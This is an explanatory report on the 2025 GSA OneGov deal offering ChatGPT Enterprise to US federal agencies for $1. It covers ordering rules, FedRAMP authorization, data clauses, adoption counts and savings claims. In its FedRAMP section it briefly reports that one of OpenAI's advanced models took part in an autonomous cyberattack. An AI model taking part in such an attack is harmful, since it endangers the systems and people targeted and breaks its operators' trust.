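# The 2025 GSA OneGov agreement offering ChatGPT Enterprise to US federal agencies for $1

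## What the agreement offered and how an agency ordered it

Under the OneGov agreement, a US federal agency could buy ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of OpenAI's chatbot for large organisations, for $1 between August 2025 and September 30, 2026. The price covered every user in the agency. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, agreed the price with OpenAI, and agencies ordered through Carahsoft, a technology reseller. The offer has lapsed, and GSA's web page for AI buyers now lists a 50% discount on metered use instead.

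### OneGov, the Schedule and the reseller

Part of GSA's job is to write contracts that other agencies can order from. The Multiple Award Schedule (MAS), called the Federal Supply Schedule in legal documents, is a standing set of these contracts, in which GSA has already settled prices and general terms with each supplier. DAU's *Contracting Cone*, a reference guide for defence purchasing staff, describes it as a simplified way to get commercial products at volume prices. An agency picks a Schedule contractor, follows a fairly short set of ordering rules, and places an order under GSA's existing contract, so it does not draft its own.

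GSA launched its OneGov strategy in April 2025 to use this buying power by negotiating once for the whole government and dealing directly with manufacturers. Agencies had historically bought software through resellers, often under separate deals and at different prices for the same product.

GSA agreed the price of the ChatGPT offer centrally with OpenAI, but the sale went through a reseller. The reseller holds the Schedule contract, quotes the price and takes the order, while OpenAI supplies the service. In the FAQ on its *OneGov IT* page, GSA calls its use of resellers for the early offers "an intentional transition period" and says it expects to move more of these offers to direct contracts over time.

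### The announcement and the contract behind it

On August 5, 2025, GSA announced that it had added Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to the Schedule. It announced the $1 offer the next day, in a release that tied the offer to three policy documents. One was America's AI Action Plan, a July 2025 White House strategy that encourages agencies to use more AI, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. The other two were memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office: M-25-21, on speeding up federal use of AI, and M-25-22, on buying it efficiently. GSA made the offer to "participating" agencies, so each agency had to decide whether to order.

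GSA and OpenAI both called the deal a partnership, but GSA carried it out by modifying Carahsoft's existing Schedule contract, not by awarding OpenAI a new one. The best public account is *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025), in which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, dismissed a competitor's protest against the offer. GSA told GAO that it had added ChatGPT to the Carahsoft contract in June 2024 through modification PS-0710. The contract also carried products from more than 300 other companies. A later modification, PS-1153, added the $1 price by revising the contract's price list.

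So ChatGPT Enterprise was already on the Schedule in August 2025, although the word "addition" in the August 5 release suggested it was new. Agencies had been able to order it from Carahsoft for about fourteen months, at a price per user. It also follows that an agency taking the $1 offer ordered from Carahsoft, under terms that GSA and Carahsoft had agreed on, and did not need to negotiate with OpenAI.

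### What the dollar covered

Most of the detailed terms come from the reseller, Carahsoft. According to its *OpenAI ChatGPT Enterprise for Government Procurement through GSA OneGov*, the contract period ran from August 14, 2025 to September 30, 2026, with the same end date for every customer. An agency's $1 therefore bought thirteen and a half months if it ordered on the first day, but six months if it ordered at the start of April 2026. The subscription did not renew automatically.

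Carahsoft also stated that there would be no "true-up" for customers on the $1 offer. Under an ordinary software licence, the supplier periodically counts the users added since signing and bills for them. An agency on the $1 offer could instead start with a pilot group of 200 people and later open the tool to 20,000 at no extra charge for the base product.

It is less clear who could order. Carahsoft listed any department, agency, board, office, commission "or other body" of the federal government, which appears to include the courts and Congress. OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) described an offer to the executive branch workforce, and in February 2026 GSA's purchasing page still listed ChatGPT as open only to the executive branch. The narrower reading seems safer because GSA and OpenAI made the deal and both described it that way. A court or congressional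 office would have had to ask whether it was eligible.

The offer also came with 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models and features. OpenAI's examples were Deep Research, for longer research tasks, and Advanced Voice Mode, for spoken conversation. GSA and OpenAI called the 60-day period "additional", which could suggest two extra months at the end, but Carahsoft placed it in the first 60 days, which makes more sense given the fixed end date. Carahsoft listed the "unlimited" use as 100 million Advanced Model Units, the credits with which OpenAI metered these features. An ordinary order from Orange County, Florida, in June 2025 included 1,000 units per seat, according to Govly's *Orange County M00000118487*, a contract-data listing. At that rate, 100 million units would serve 100,000 seats, so few agencies would have come near the limit in two months.

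The agreement included basic training at no further charge. Agency staff could take introductory courses on OpenAI's teaching site, the OpenAI Academy, and join an online community for government users. OpenAI and GSA also described custom training and partner-led sessions as "available", and agencies could buy this kind of help as an extra.

### Paid extras, and what the base product left out

Carahsoft offered three kinds of add-on in its purchase guide: packs of Advanced Model Units, a support bundle from OpenAI, and longer support packages from two consulting firms, Slalom and Boston Consulting Group. Carahsoft gave prices only on request. Slalom published the length and size of its four packages.

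| Extra | What it added | Length or size |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced Model Unit packs | Credits for advanced models and features, with volume discounts | Sized to usage; ended with the offer |
| Gov Success Bundle (OpenAI) | A dedicated engagement manager, structured training, launch workshops, adoption tracking, enhanced 24-hour support | Five tiers, for 1,000 to 50,000 users |
| Starter (Slalom) | Workshops, base training, an adoption plan | 5 weeks, 5,000 to 25,000 users |
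| Foundation (Slalom) | Base training, a network of staff "champions", executive coaching | 12 weeks, 5,000 to 50,000 users |
| Momentum (Slalom) | Foundation plus 14 more weeks of coaching | 26 weeks, 5,000 to over 100,000 users |
| Scale & Sustain (Slalom) | Momentum plus 26 more weeks of support | 52 weeks, 5,000 to over 100,000 users |

On these published tiers, an agency with a few hundred staff was too small for any of the support packages.

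The credit packs mattered most for everyday use because, after the first 60 days, an agency that wanted heavy use of the advanced features had to buy them. Carahsoft advertised the packs as a way to ensure "uninterrupted access" to those features. Neither GSA nor Carahsoft stated how much advanced use, if any, the $1 product still included from day 61. OpenAI describes its current credit-based Enterprise plans as giving each seat a baseline of access, with credits for anything beyond it. It lists Deep Research, the slower "thinking" models, image generation, voice and the coding tool Codex among the features that credits unlock. Those are commercial terms from 2026, so they are only a guide to how the federal version worked.

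The $1 offer almost certainly did not include access to the application programming interface (API). An API lets an agency's own software send text to a model and use the answer, for example to sort incoming forms, without an employee typing into a chat window. GSA, OpenAI and Carahsoft did not mention the API when they described what the $1 bought, and Carahsoft did not list it among the extras. OpenAI's government page treats ChatGPT and the API as separate products. For ChatGPT Business, the plan for smaller organisations, OpenAI states that a subscription includes no API usage and that it bills the API separately. Neither GSA nor the two companies explicitly excluded the API from the federal offer in writing, but an agency that planned to build ChatGPT into its own systems would have been unwise to count on the $1 offer to cover it.

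### Per agency or per user, August or September

Around May 1, 2026, GSA's *OneGov IT* page listed different terms from the ones above. It gave the price as "$1 per user" and the expiry date as August 13, 2026.

Strong evidence indicates that the $1 price was per agency, not per user. GSA put "$1 per agency pricing" in the heading of its original release, and OpenAI used the same unit. A GSA spokesperson told the Washington Examiner, in *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, that an agency would pay $1 for the year "whether an agency has 1,000 users or 5,000". By mid-August 2026 GSA had changed the listing from "per user" to "$1 per Agency". The earlier wording was a mistake, and GSA left it up long enough to mislead people.

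GSA's older listing gave the end date as August 13, 2026, probably because GSA had announced a one-year offer and counted the year from August 14, 2025, when Carahsoft's contract period began. Carahsoft's own terms gave September 30, 2026, the last day of the federal fiscal year. GSA's corrected listing gave the same date, and FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reported in September 2026 that the $1 deal was still running and would end that month. September 30 was therefore the real end date, and an agency that relied on the older listing would have planned to lose access 48 days too early.

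### The price for 1,000 users

Before the offer, ChatGPT Enterprise cost $191 per user per year on the Schedule, according to the GSA spokesperson. An agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 for a year. Under the offer it paid $1 in total, or a tenth of a cent per user. An agency with 5,000 users also paid $1, instead of $955,000. If the mistaken "per user" listing had been right, the 1,000-user agency would have owed $1,000.

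The $191 figure is itself a government price. Orange County paid Carahsoft $348 a seat for 500 seats in June 2025 under a different purchasing contract. At that rate, 1,000 users would cost $348,000. The spokesperson described the $1 product as "the same version of ChatGPT" but did not say how many advanced credits came with the $191 subscription, so the two may not have included quite the same amount of use.

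### Placing an order

In practice an order went roughly as follows.

1. The agency decided what it wanted the tool for. GSA advised buyers to define the problem first, to try a small user group, and to check whether they already had an AI tool through existing software. It also told them to involve the chief information officer, the chief AI officer, and the officials responsible for data, security and privacy.
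2. The security staff worked out whether the agency could grant an authority to operate, its own formal decision to accept the risk of running the system.
3. The chief information officer, the chief AI officer or a delegate contacted GSA's National Customer Service Center or OpenAI. GSA kept the detailed instructions for redeeming each discount in a sheet that only authenticated government users could open.
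4. The agency asked Carahsoft for a quote on the Schedule for the $1 base product, which had the product code CHATGPTENTBASE-FED. Slalom also described a second route through USAi, GSA's own AI evaluation suite. There the agency signed an agreement with GSA and accepted GSA's authority to operate.
5. A contracting officer or cardholder applied the ordering rules, placed the order and kept a record of it.

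The fifth step required less for a $1 order than GSA's general guidance suggests. GSA's OneGov FAQ said that agencies still had to compete their purchases and follow subpart 8.4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main purchasing rulebook, "including obtaining quotes, documenting fair opportunity" and observing any agency-specific thresholds. That is correct for OneGov in general, but the duties under FAR 8.4 depend on the value of the order, as *Ordering procedures for supplies, and services not requiring a statement of work* (2026) sets out, and $1 falls in the lowest band.

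The bands turn on two limits. The micro-purchase threshold was $10,000 for most purchases when the offer opened and $15,000 from October 2025. The simplified acquisition threshold was $250,000 and then $350,000. With the prices above, the rules work out like this:

| Order | Value | What FAR 8.4 asked of the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of users under the offer | $1 | Order from any Schedule contractor that can meet the need |
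| 1,000 users at $191 | $191,000 | Compare at least three Schedule contractors, or document why not |
| 5,000 users at $191 | $955,000 | Request quotes competitively, or approve a written justification for not doing so |

The $1 price therefore exempted agencies from most of the ordering procedure. An agency was supposed to try to spread its business among contractors, but it did not have to seek a second quote. It still had to record which Schedule contracts it had considered, what it bought, how much it paid and why it chose that supplier.

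GSA rewrote these rules while the offer was running. Calhoun and Tekus (2026), in *Updates to MAS Ordering Procedures*, told contractors and buyers that the new version drops formal evaluation plans and scoring and stops treating supplies and services separately. The process for a $1 order hardly changed. Under the new text, *Ordering under the Federal Supply Schedule*, an agency may still make a micro-purchase from any Schedule contractor, and may place the order orally or with a government purchase card. It must check that the contractor is not on the federal exclusion list, but it does not have to judge whether the price is fair and reasonable, because GSA has already done so for the Schedule contract. The ordering agency therefore did not have to ask why a product that used to cost $191 per person now cost $1.

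The extras could bring the heavier rules back, because a pack of credits or a year of consulting for 50,000 users might well exceed the micro-purchase threshold. ChatGPT credits also work only with ChatGPT, and under the new rules an agency may buy a brand-name item only if the brand is essential and the agency's market research shows that similar products would not do. If the agency also wants to buy from a single source, a contracting officer must explain in writing why only that source will do. Above the simplified acquisition threshold, the justification must be based on one of five statutory exceptions, and the agency must normally publish it within 14 days of the award. One exception covers a "logical follow-on" to an order the agency had already placed competitively, but a $1 order for which nobody else had quoted looks like a weak basis for using it.

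## Security and data conditions for federal use

After an agency ordered ChatGPT Enterprise, its staff still needed permission to use it for government work. When GSA adds a product to the Schedule, it does not judge whether the product is safe for an agency's data. For a cloud service, that judgment normally involves a central security review and then a decision by the agency itself.

### FedRAMP and the authority to operate

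The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) conducts the central review. According to FedRAMP's timeline, Congress put the program into law in December 2022 as a "standardized, reusable approach" to assessing cloud services that process unclassified information. FedRAMP reviews a service once, and every agency can then reuse the evidence.

FedRAMP has traditionally had three impact levels, based on the harm a breach would do: limited at Low, serious at Moderate, and severe or catastrophic at High. Moderate is the most common. On May 4, 2026, FedRAMP renamed its authorizations "certifications" and replaced the levels with classes. Class B corresponds to Low, Class C to Moderate and Class D to High, while Class A is a new entry level. OpenAI still uses the older names.

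An agency then has to make its own decision, usually in this order:

1. It works out what information staff will put into the tool, and which impact level that information falls under.
2. It checks the FedRAMP Marketplace, a public list of reviewed services, for an authorization at that level or higher.
3. Its security staff read the evidence and plan the agency's share of the work, such as controlling logins, keeping logs and training users.
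4. A senior official accepts the remaining risk in writing. The document is an authority to operate or, where the agency relies on an assessment that someone else has done, an authority to use (ATU).
5. Staff start using the tool within the limits of that decision.

FedScoop's *ChatGPT gets one step closer to widespread government use* pointed out in September 2025 that an agency can still issue its own approval if the Marketplace has nothing suitable at step 2. The agency then has to gather and judge the security evidence itself, which is slow. Several people told FedScoop that the very low AI prices looked like an attempt to push agencies into approving these tools faster.

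### What OpenAI promised and what GSA had approved

OpenAI's one firm promise about data in August 2025 was that it did not use ChatGPT Enterprise customers' business data, "including inputs or outputs", to train or improve its models, and that the same safeguards would apply to federal use. Employees' questions, the documents they uploaded and the answers they received would therefore not be used for training. OpenAI repeated the promise in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), its announcement of the successor agreement.

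The promise to keep agency data out of training is useful but narrow. A company can keep it and still lose data to an intruder, store it in the wrong country or let too many of its own staff read it. FedRAMP is meant to check for weaknesses of that kind. Neowin's *U.S. feds get ChatGPT Enterprise access for only $1 a year* was therefore wrong to conclude from this promise that agencies "should not need to worry" about the security of data their employees shared.

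It is harder to establish what GSA itself had approved. Neowin reported that GSA had issued an ATU for ChatGPT Enterprise, and The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT Enterprise to the U.S. Government for $1* reported much the same. But when GSA (2025) announced the offer, it did not mention an ATU, an authority to operate or FedRAMP, and OpenAI's announcement does not mention them either. The reports may well be right. FedRAMP's listing for ChatGPT later counted one agency letter of this kind, which would fit an approval by GSA alone. (The count is weak evidence, because FedRAMP admits that it lacks good data on how widely agencies use its pilot products.)

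An ATU from GSA would have covered only GSA's own use. Other agencies still had to make their own authorization decisions, unless they used USAi, GSA's evaluation suite, and accepted GSA's authority to operate for it.

### Ask Sage's objection

Ask Sage, a company that helps organisations use AI models, attacked the offer on these grounds. It filed its protest on August 15, 2025, the day after the contract period began. Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* reported three security complaints:

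- ChatGPT Enterprise ran on OpenAI's public cloud without FedRAMP authorization, so agencies could not properly assess the risk.
- It did not meet the rules for controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is information that is not secret but that law or policy still requires agencies to protect. Many personnel, tax and law enforcement records are CUI.
- It did not meet the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which restrict the export of defence equipment and technical data. Ask Sage argued that this effectively shut out the Defense Department.

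Nicolas Chaillan, Ask Sage's chief executive and a former chief software officer of the Air Force, accused GSA of making a commercial product look like a federal version.

Ask Sage was right about the central fact in its protest, that OpenAI was not on the FedRAMP Marketplace in August 2025. OpenAI had said in January that it was working toward FedRAMP Moderate and High. Ask Sage was a competitor with an obvious interest in the outcome, and GAO dismissed the protest. The company also overstated the consequence, since an agency could do its own assessment. But few agencies would have wanted to do that work for a one-year trial, and an agency that skipped it had no good basis for letting staff enter CUI.

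### From no authorization to Moderate

On August 12, two days before the offer opened, the council of federal chief information officers asked FedRAMP to prioritize conversational AI services. GSA announced the priority scheme on August 25 (GSA, 2025). The scheme relied on FedRAMP 20x, a new, faster kind of review that replaces much of the written description of a service's security with measurable indicators and automated checks.

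To qualify for a quicker review, a provider had to separate and protect customer data and offer controls such as single sign-on and role-based access. It also had to show demand from at least five of the largest agencies or have the council's recommendation. The provider also had to be on the Schedule, so ChatGPT's listing there helped it qualify, although the listing could not clear it for use. FedRAMP (2025) put ChatGPT Enterprise first on its priority list and planned to finish the review at the Low level by early November.

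The scheme also removed the traditional requirement that a company find an agency willing to sponsor it through the review. OpenAI had discussed sponsorship with the foreign aid agency USAID, its first enterprise customer in government, but the administration mostly shut USAID down in early 2025.

OpenAI missed the November target. The government shutdown, which began on October 1 and lasted about six weeks, stopped FedRAMP from meeting providers, as FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* explains. In December, FedRAMP (2025) told its board that three AI services would probably finish in January. It planned to act as the assessor for the first time, which saved time but removed the outside check that an independent firm normally provides. The same post described the aim as "legitimizing the use of these heavily discounted, available services", although GSA had already been selling them to agencies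 for four months.

FedRAMP's listing gives January 9, 2026 as the date of ChatGPT's certification. That approval must have been at the Low level, because FedRAMP granted its first Moderate approvals under 20x on March 6. OpenAI (2026) announced the Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API on April 27. A reader who sees the January date beside the product's current class could easily think the Moderate authorization came about three and a half months earlier than it did.

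The $1 offer ran for nearly five months without FedRAMP authorization, then for about three and a half months with authorization at the Low level, and for its last five months at the Moderate level.

All of this happened under the pilot version of 20x. FedRAMP published its permanent rules in June 2026. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported in November that Perplexity was the first company to earn a full Class C certification under those rules. ChatGPT still held a pilot certification at that point. Agencies can use a service with a pilot certification, and FedRAMP says many do, but OpenAI had not yet shown that ChatGPT met the permanent rules.

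### What the authorization covered

The authorization applies to a separate version of ChatGPT Enterprise, with its own workspaces and fewer features. In July 2026, while the offer was still running, OpenAI told customers that this version did not initially include everything in the commercial product. By November, the web version still supported only the ordinary chat mode, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*. Its web search was "offline", using pages OpenAI had already stored, so results could be out of date. The desktop app offered more, including the coding tool Codex. The features OpenAI listed as available did not include Deep Research or Advanced Voice Mode, the two advanced features it had given as examples in August 2025.

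An agency that started early also had to check which version it had, because a commercial workspace does not become a FedRAMP one when OpenAI gains an authorization. OpenAI says customers have to arrange a one-time migration to a new workspace with their account team. The migration can copy conversations but not attached files. An agency that began in autumn 2025 and never migrated could have been using a product outside the authorization while believing that the April announcement covered it.

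For civilian agencies, the Moderate authorization resolved most of Ask Sage's complaint about CUI, because federal rules require at least Moderate protection for CUI. It did not resolve the complaint about export-controlled data or clear the product for the Defense Department's more sensitive unclassified work. OpenAI lists ChatGPT as having neither FedRAMP High nor Impact Level 5, a Defense Department standard for such work. The company directs agencies with more sensitive workloads to other products, such as ChatGPT Gov, which agencies host themselves on Microsoft's cloud.

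FedRAMP assesses how a provider runs and protects its service, but not whether a model's answers are correct or how the model behaves. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI added its GPT-5.6 models to the authorized service in August 2026, weeks after one of its advanced models had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack. An agency worried about such behavior had to address it in its own risk decision.

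### Data location, administrator controls and the draft AI clause

Carahsoft also advertised US-only data residency for the $1 product, along with "granular administrative controls" that let an agency manage how its staff used the tool. Both help with ordinary security, but storing data in the United States does not solve the ITAR problem, because showing controlled technical data to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the country.

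These were features of the product. GSA also tried to write data protection into its contracts. On March 6, 2026 it published a draft clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, for AI sold through the Schedule or used by contractors in their work for the government. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes these main duties on data:

- **Ownership.** The government owns its prompts and documents, the system's answers and logs, and any customised model that a supplier builds for it.
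- **Use.** Suppliers may not train any model on this data, or use it to guide their marketing, sales or other business decisions.
- **Access.** Suppliers must keep it separate from other customers' data. Their staff may read it only when strictly necessary, and the government must be able to see a record of each access.
- **Location.** Suppliers need the agency's written consent to store or send data outside the agreed places and services.
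- **Incidents.** Suppliers must report a confirmed or suspected cyber incident within 72 hours.
- **Leaving.** Agencies must be able to export all their data, including chat histories, in open formats.

This goes well beyond OpenAI's promise not to train on agency data. It would also make that promise a contractual duty and override any conflicting commercial terms. The GSA contract holder would be responsible. For the $1 offer, that was Carahsoft, which would have had to answer for how OpenAI handled data on systems Carahsoft did not run.

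GSA revised its draft AI clause and published it as a proposed rule on June 17, 2026. The rule received more than 75 comments by the August deadline, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it does not control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia feared that the rule would shut out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because their publishers may have no dealings with the government and could not meet the rule's terms. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade group, argued that contractors cannot stop a commercial AI provider's staff from reviewing content. Some companies warned that they might sell to the government outside GSA's contracts.

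The objection about control has some force for a reseller like Carahsoft, which could pass the duties on to OpenAI but could not carry them out itself. It is much weaker for a developer that sells its own hosted service, because it decides who can read the data and where the data goes.

The clause almost certainly never applied to the $1 offer. It was still a proposed rule on August 20, 2026, six weeks before the offer ended. For the clause to apply, GSA would have had to address the comments, issue a final rule and change Carahsoft's contract in those six weeks.

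### Three tasks under the authorization

Suppose an agency took the $1 offer on the first day and wanted to use ChatGPT for three jobs. The table shows its position in each period, assuming it had signed its own authority to operate and used the FedRAMP version once that version existed.

| Task | August 14, 2025 to January 8, 2026 (no FedRAMP authorization) | January 9 to April 26, 2026 (Low) | April 27 to September 30, 2026 (Moderate) |
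|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize a public report | Only if the agency assessed the product itself | Allowed | Allowed |
| Draft letters from personnel records | Only if the agency assessed the product itself, to at least the Moderate standard | Not on the strength of the Low authorization | Allowed, if the agency's approval covered such records |
| Analyse classified material | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |

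The agency had to approve the tool, and someone had to check the summary for mistakes, even for a public report.

Personnel records contain home addresses, health details and disciplinary findings, so most need Moderate protection. Some files, such as background investigations, might need more. The agency's privacy staff would also have had to agree to this use.

Agencies could not use ChatGPT Enterprise for classified material at any point. The law limits FedRAMP to unclassified information, so even a High authorization would not have allowed it. An agency would have needed a separate system approved for classified work.

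## How many agencies and employees used it, and what was saved

Neither GSA nor OpenAI has published how many agencies took the $1 offer, or how many employees used ChatGPT under it. Both have published larger figures that include other products or other levels of government, and press reports have often presented these as counts of users. GSA has counted orders and employees with logins, but there is little evidence on how many employees use the tool regularly or whether it helps them do tasks faster or better.

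### Orders, access and use

In May 2026 Birgit Smeltzer, director of GSA's Office of IT Products, said agencies had placed "more than 120 orders" through OneGov's AI offers, giving about 3.4 million people access to the technology (Government Executive, *OneGov AI deals are now reaching millions of federal users, GSA says*, 2026). By September, GSA said roughly 3.5 million federal employees had access. These figures cover all the AI products sold through OneGov, including Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. The number of orders is also not the number of agencies, since one department could order several products.

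The access figure is probably imprecise. The federal government has only a little over two million civilian employees outside the Postal Service, so GSA must have included other groups, such as military personnel or contractors, or counted some people more than once. Employees with access to more than one tool could easily be counted twice. The Indian Health Service, for example, gave staff links to both ChatGPT and Gemini in its *DIS Newsletter* (2026).

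In August 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson claimed over 1 million users across federal, state and local governments, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). A month later, OpenAI wrote that more than one million government employees "already have access" to ChatGPT. Both figures probably come from the same count, which would then be of people with access, whether or not they used it. The count also includes many state employees. Massachusetts alone announced in February that it would offer ChatGPT to its 40,000-person executive branch, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The number of federal employees with access was therefore probably below a million, and the number who used it regularly was probably lower still.

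For agencies, the closest thing to a count is the same spokesperson's remark that OneGov had helped start partnerships with "dozens of federal organizations".

| What was counted | Published figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | More than 120 (May 2026) | All OneGov AI offers |
| People with access | About 3.4 million (May 2026), then 3.5 million (September 2026) | All OneGov AI offers |
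| People with access | More than 1 million (September 2026) | ChatGPT, at all levels of government |
| People who had used a tool | Several thousand (May 2026) | Only GSA's USAi suite |
| Active users under the $1 offer | None published | |
| Work improved | Participants' own estimates | Two state pilots and one federal exercise |

FedScoop wrote that "millions of federal employees have been using" ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude under OneGov, but the figures in its article show only that millions could have used them.

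### Departments that adopted ChatGPT

Felipe Millon, OpenAI's head of government sales, said the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was the first agency to take the $1 offer, according to FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders*. HHS approved its *Privacy Threshold Analysis* (2025) for ChatGPT on August 29, 2025, fifteen days after the contract period began.

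In that document, HHS said it planned to make ChatGPT available in all its operating divisions and expected to hold account details for 50,000 to 99,999 employees and contractors. That range is a size band on a form that was completed before most staff could have logged in, so it reflects planned access.

HHS listed uses including drafting, editing, summarizing, translation, meeting preparation, help with code, and "Wellness & Self-Reflection". Staff could not enter personal or health information, controlled unclassified information, procurement-sensitive material, or "internal deliberative or pre-decisional content". The last restriction probably affected policy staff the most, because it kept them from using ChatGPT to edit a memo recommending a change to a regulation, though they could still ask it to explain the published regulation.

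The form also contains a claim that ChatGPT "will train the model on personal inputs for optimization", which is the opposite of what OpenAI promises its business customers. HHS probably made a mistake, but an employee who read the form would have had good reason to be wary.

Evidence for other departments is weaker. Smeltzer named Veterans Affairs, Transportation and State as users of OneGov's AI offers but did not say which products they had ordered. The OneGov purchase Transportation is known for is a five-year, $89 million contract for Google Workspace, so Smeltzer may not have been referring to ChatGPT. OpenAI credits ChatGPT with speeding up a fusion-research model at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory but does not tie that work to the $1 offer.

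### Why some officials hesitated

Unlike many of the technology officials FedScoop quoted, Mike Horton, the Transportation Department's acting chief AI officer until November 2025, was not enthusiastic about OneGov. His main objection was that a contract should follow an agency's own needs. Two agencies may use the same product for quite different jobs, so each needs its own statement of work, which sets out what the supplier must deliver. He also worried that an agency may struggle to make its supplier meet the agency's goals if GSA's contracting officers stand between them.

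Another AI leader, still in government, complained that GSA has long had poor customer service and that its staff have little incentive to help anyone outside their chain of command. FedScoop also reported the objection that the AI companies were not paying to connect their tools to agencies' existing systems and procedures.

Lawrence Hale, a senior GSA technology official, replied that GSA negotiates prices and terms but "does not see itself as a middle-man" for product support. Millon likewise said that agencies deal directly with OpenAI once the paperwork is done. These replies largely answer the complaint about customer service. They answer Horton's first point less well, because a $1 order was for a standard subscription. For example, an agency that wanted ChatGPT to help sort grant applications would have got access to the chatbot, but no commitment from OpenAI on how accurately it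 would sort them.

Emily Murphy, a former head of GSA, pointed out that an agency paying full price would face the same integration costs. But a $1 price can lead an agency to start a project it would otherwise have skipped, and the agency then has to pay for the rest of it.

### The $1.4 billion savings claim

GSA estimated in September 2026 that OneGov had saved about $1.68 billion since its launch, including about $1.4 billion from AI agreements. The AI savings equal $400 for each of 3.5 million employees. At the old Schedule price of $191 a year, 3.5 million ChatGPT subscriptions would have cost about $670 million, less than half of GSA's estimate for AI savings.

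GSA may have reached the higher figure by counting two or three products for the same employee, adding up more than one year of use, or measuring the discount from a commercial price above the Schedule price. It has not published a calculation or a breakdown by supplier, but ChatGPT's share must be fairly modest. Even if all of OpenAI's one million users had been federal employees on the $1 offer, the saving against the Schedule price would have been $191 million a year, or about a seventh of the total.

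GSA's *End of Year OneGov Update* (2025) contains the closest thing to a published method for estimating savings. It tells companies how to propose new discounts and asks them to make their "projected cost savings/avoidance" clear and easy to understand. So for new offers, at least, the projection comes from the supplier, before any agency has ordered. GSA's phrase also combines two different measures. A saving means that an agency spends less than it did before, while cost avoidance means that it pays less than some price it might have faced.

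The total's growth is also hard to follow. Savings from all OneGov deals were $1.1 billion in April 2026, according to GSA's *OneGov Saves Taxpayers $1.1 Billion in First Year*, and in May they were $1.15 billion. By mid-August AI offers alone accounted for $1.4 billion, so savings from AI must have risen by at least $250 million in about three months, though the number of employees with access hardly changed. GSA may add savings month by month as subscriptions run, which would explain the pattern, but it has not said so.

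The larger problem is the comparison with list price. Take an agency with 1,000 employees that gave all of them ChatGPT for $1:

| What the agency would have bought at $191 | Saving against the Schedule price | Money it actually kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 subscriptions | $190,999 | $190,999 |
| 100 subscriptions | $190,999 | $19,099 |
| None | $190,999 | Nothing; it spent $1 more |

The extra subscriptions in the bottom two rows may still have been worth having, depending on what staff did with them. A discount on software that an agency already buys for everyone, such as an office suite, is much closer to the top row. Murphy considered a deal good if the buyer got something it needed for less than it was willing to pay.

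Agencies' orders from the fourteen months when ChatGPT was on the Schedule at the ordinary price would be the best evidence of what they were willing to pay, but GSA has not published those either. Pennsylvania's state government spent $108,000 on licences, training and support for its ChatGPT pilot, according to Spotlight PA (2025). That is about $617 for each of 175 employees, which suggests that the licence was only part of the cost of getting people to use the tool.

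Smeltzer thinks the total may be too low because some agencies used OneGov prices as leverage in their own negotiations, Washington Technology's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (2026) reported. That is plausible, and those savings would be real. But agencies would almost certainly have bought far less of a new kind of product at full price than at $1, and this probably matters much more. The $1.4 billion looks like an estimate of the discounts' value at list price, and actual federal spending probably fell by much less.

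The 2026 agreement requires OpenAI to give GSA data on usage and cost savings, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post summarizing GSA's terms. The usage data would fill a gap if GSA published it. The savings figure would need as much scrutiny as the current one, because it would come from the company selling the product.

### Pennsylvania's 95 minutes a day

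When OpenAI launched the $1 offer, it stated that Pennsylvania employees using ChatGPT had saved an average of about 95 minutes a day on routine tasks. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025), the source of the figure, labels it as an estimate by participants in an exit survey, which OpenAI did not mention.

The pilot ran from March 2024 to March 2025. The state gave ChatGPT Enterprise to 175 volunteers from 14 agencies, and 136 of them provided feedback. Participants answered a survey every two weeks for about eight weeks and another at the end. They also received onboarding, live workshops from OpenAI and weekly office hours, which is more help than many federal employees would have had with the basic $1 product.

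Pennsylvania warned that the group was not representative of its workforce. It described no comparison group, so readers can't tell how much faster similar employees worked with ChatGPT than without it. People are also poor at estimating how long a task would have taken by another method, and the state did not time any tasks to check those estimates.

Other results from the same pilot cast doubt on whether 95 minutes was typical. Participants estimated that they used ChatGPT for 35 minutes a day, and the state did not say whether it had subtracted that time to get the 95 minutes. Nearly half were "sporadic" users who used it only as needed. On average, participants had expected to use it for six tasks but reported using it for about half as many. Only 4% said they did not use it or had stopped, but Pennsylvania thought this figure was too low because people who gave up may have ignored the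 surveys.

The pilot is decent evidence that many willing employees found ChatGPT useful, especially for writing, research and summaries. ChatGPT also made serious errors, including inventing legal cases. The pilot is weak evidence of how much time employees saved, so it would be a mistake to multiply 95 minutes by the number of federal employees with access.

### North Carolina's 85%

OpenAI's other example was that 85% of participants in a 12-week North Carolina pilot reported a positive experience. This figure measures satisfaction, so it would not be evidence of higher productivity even with many more participants. The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer's *Lessons from NC Treasurer’s Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) drew on feedback from 36 employees between March and June 2025. If all 36 answered the question, 85% is about 31 people.

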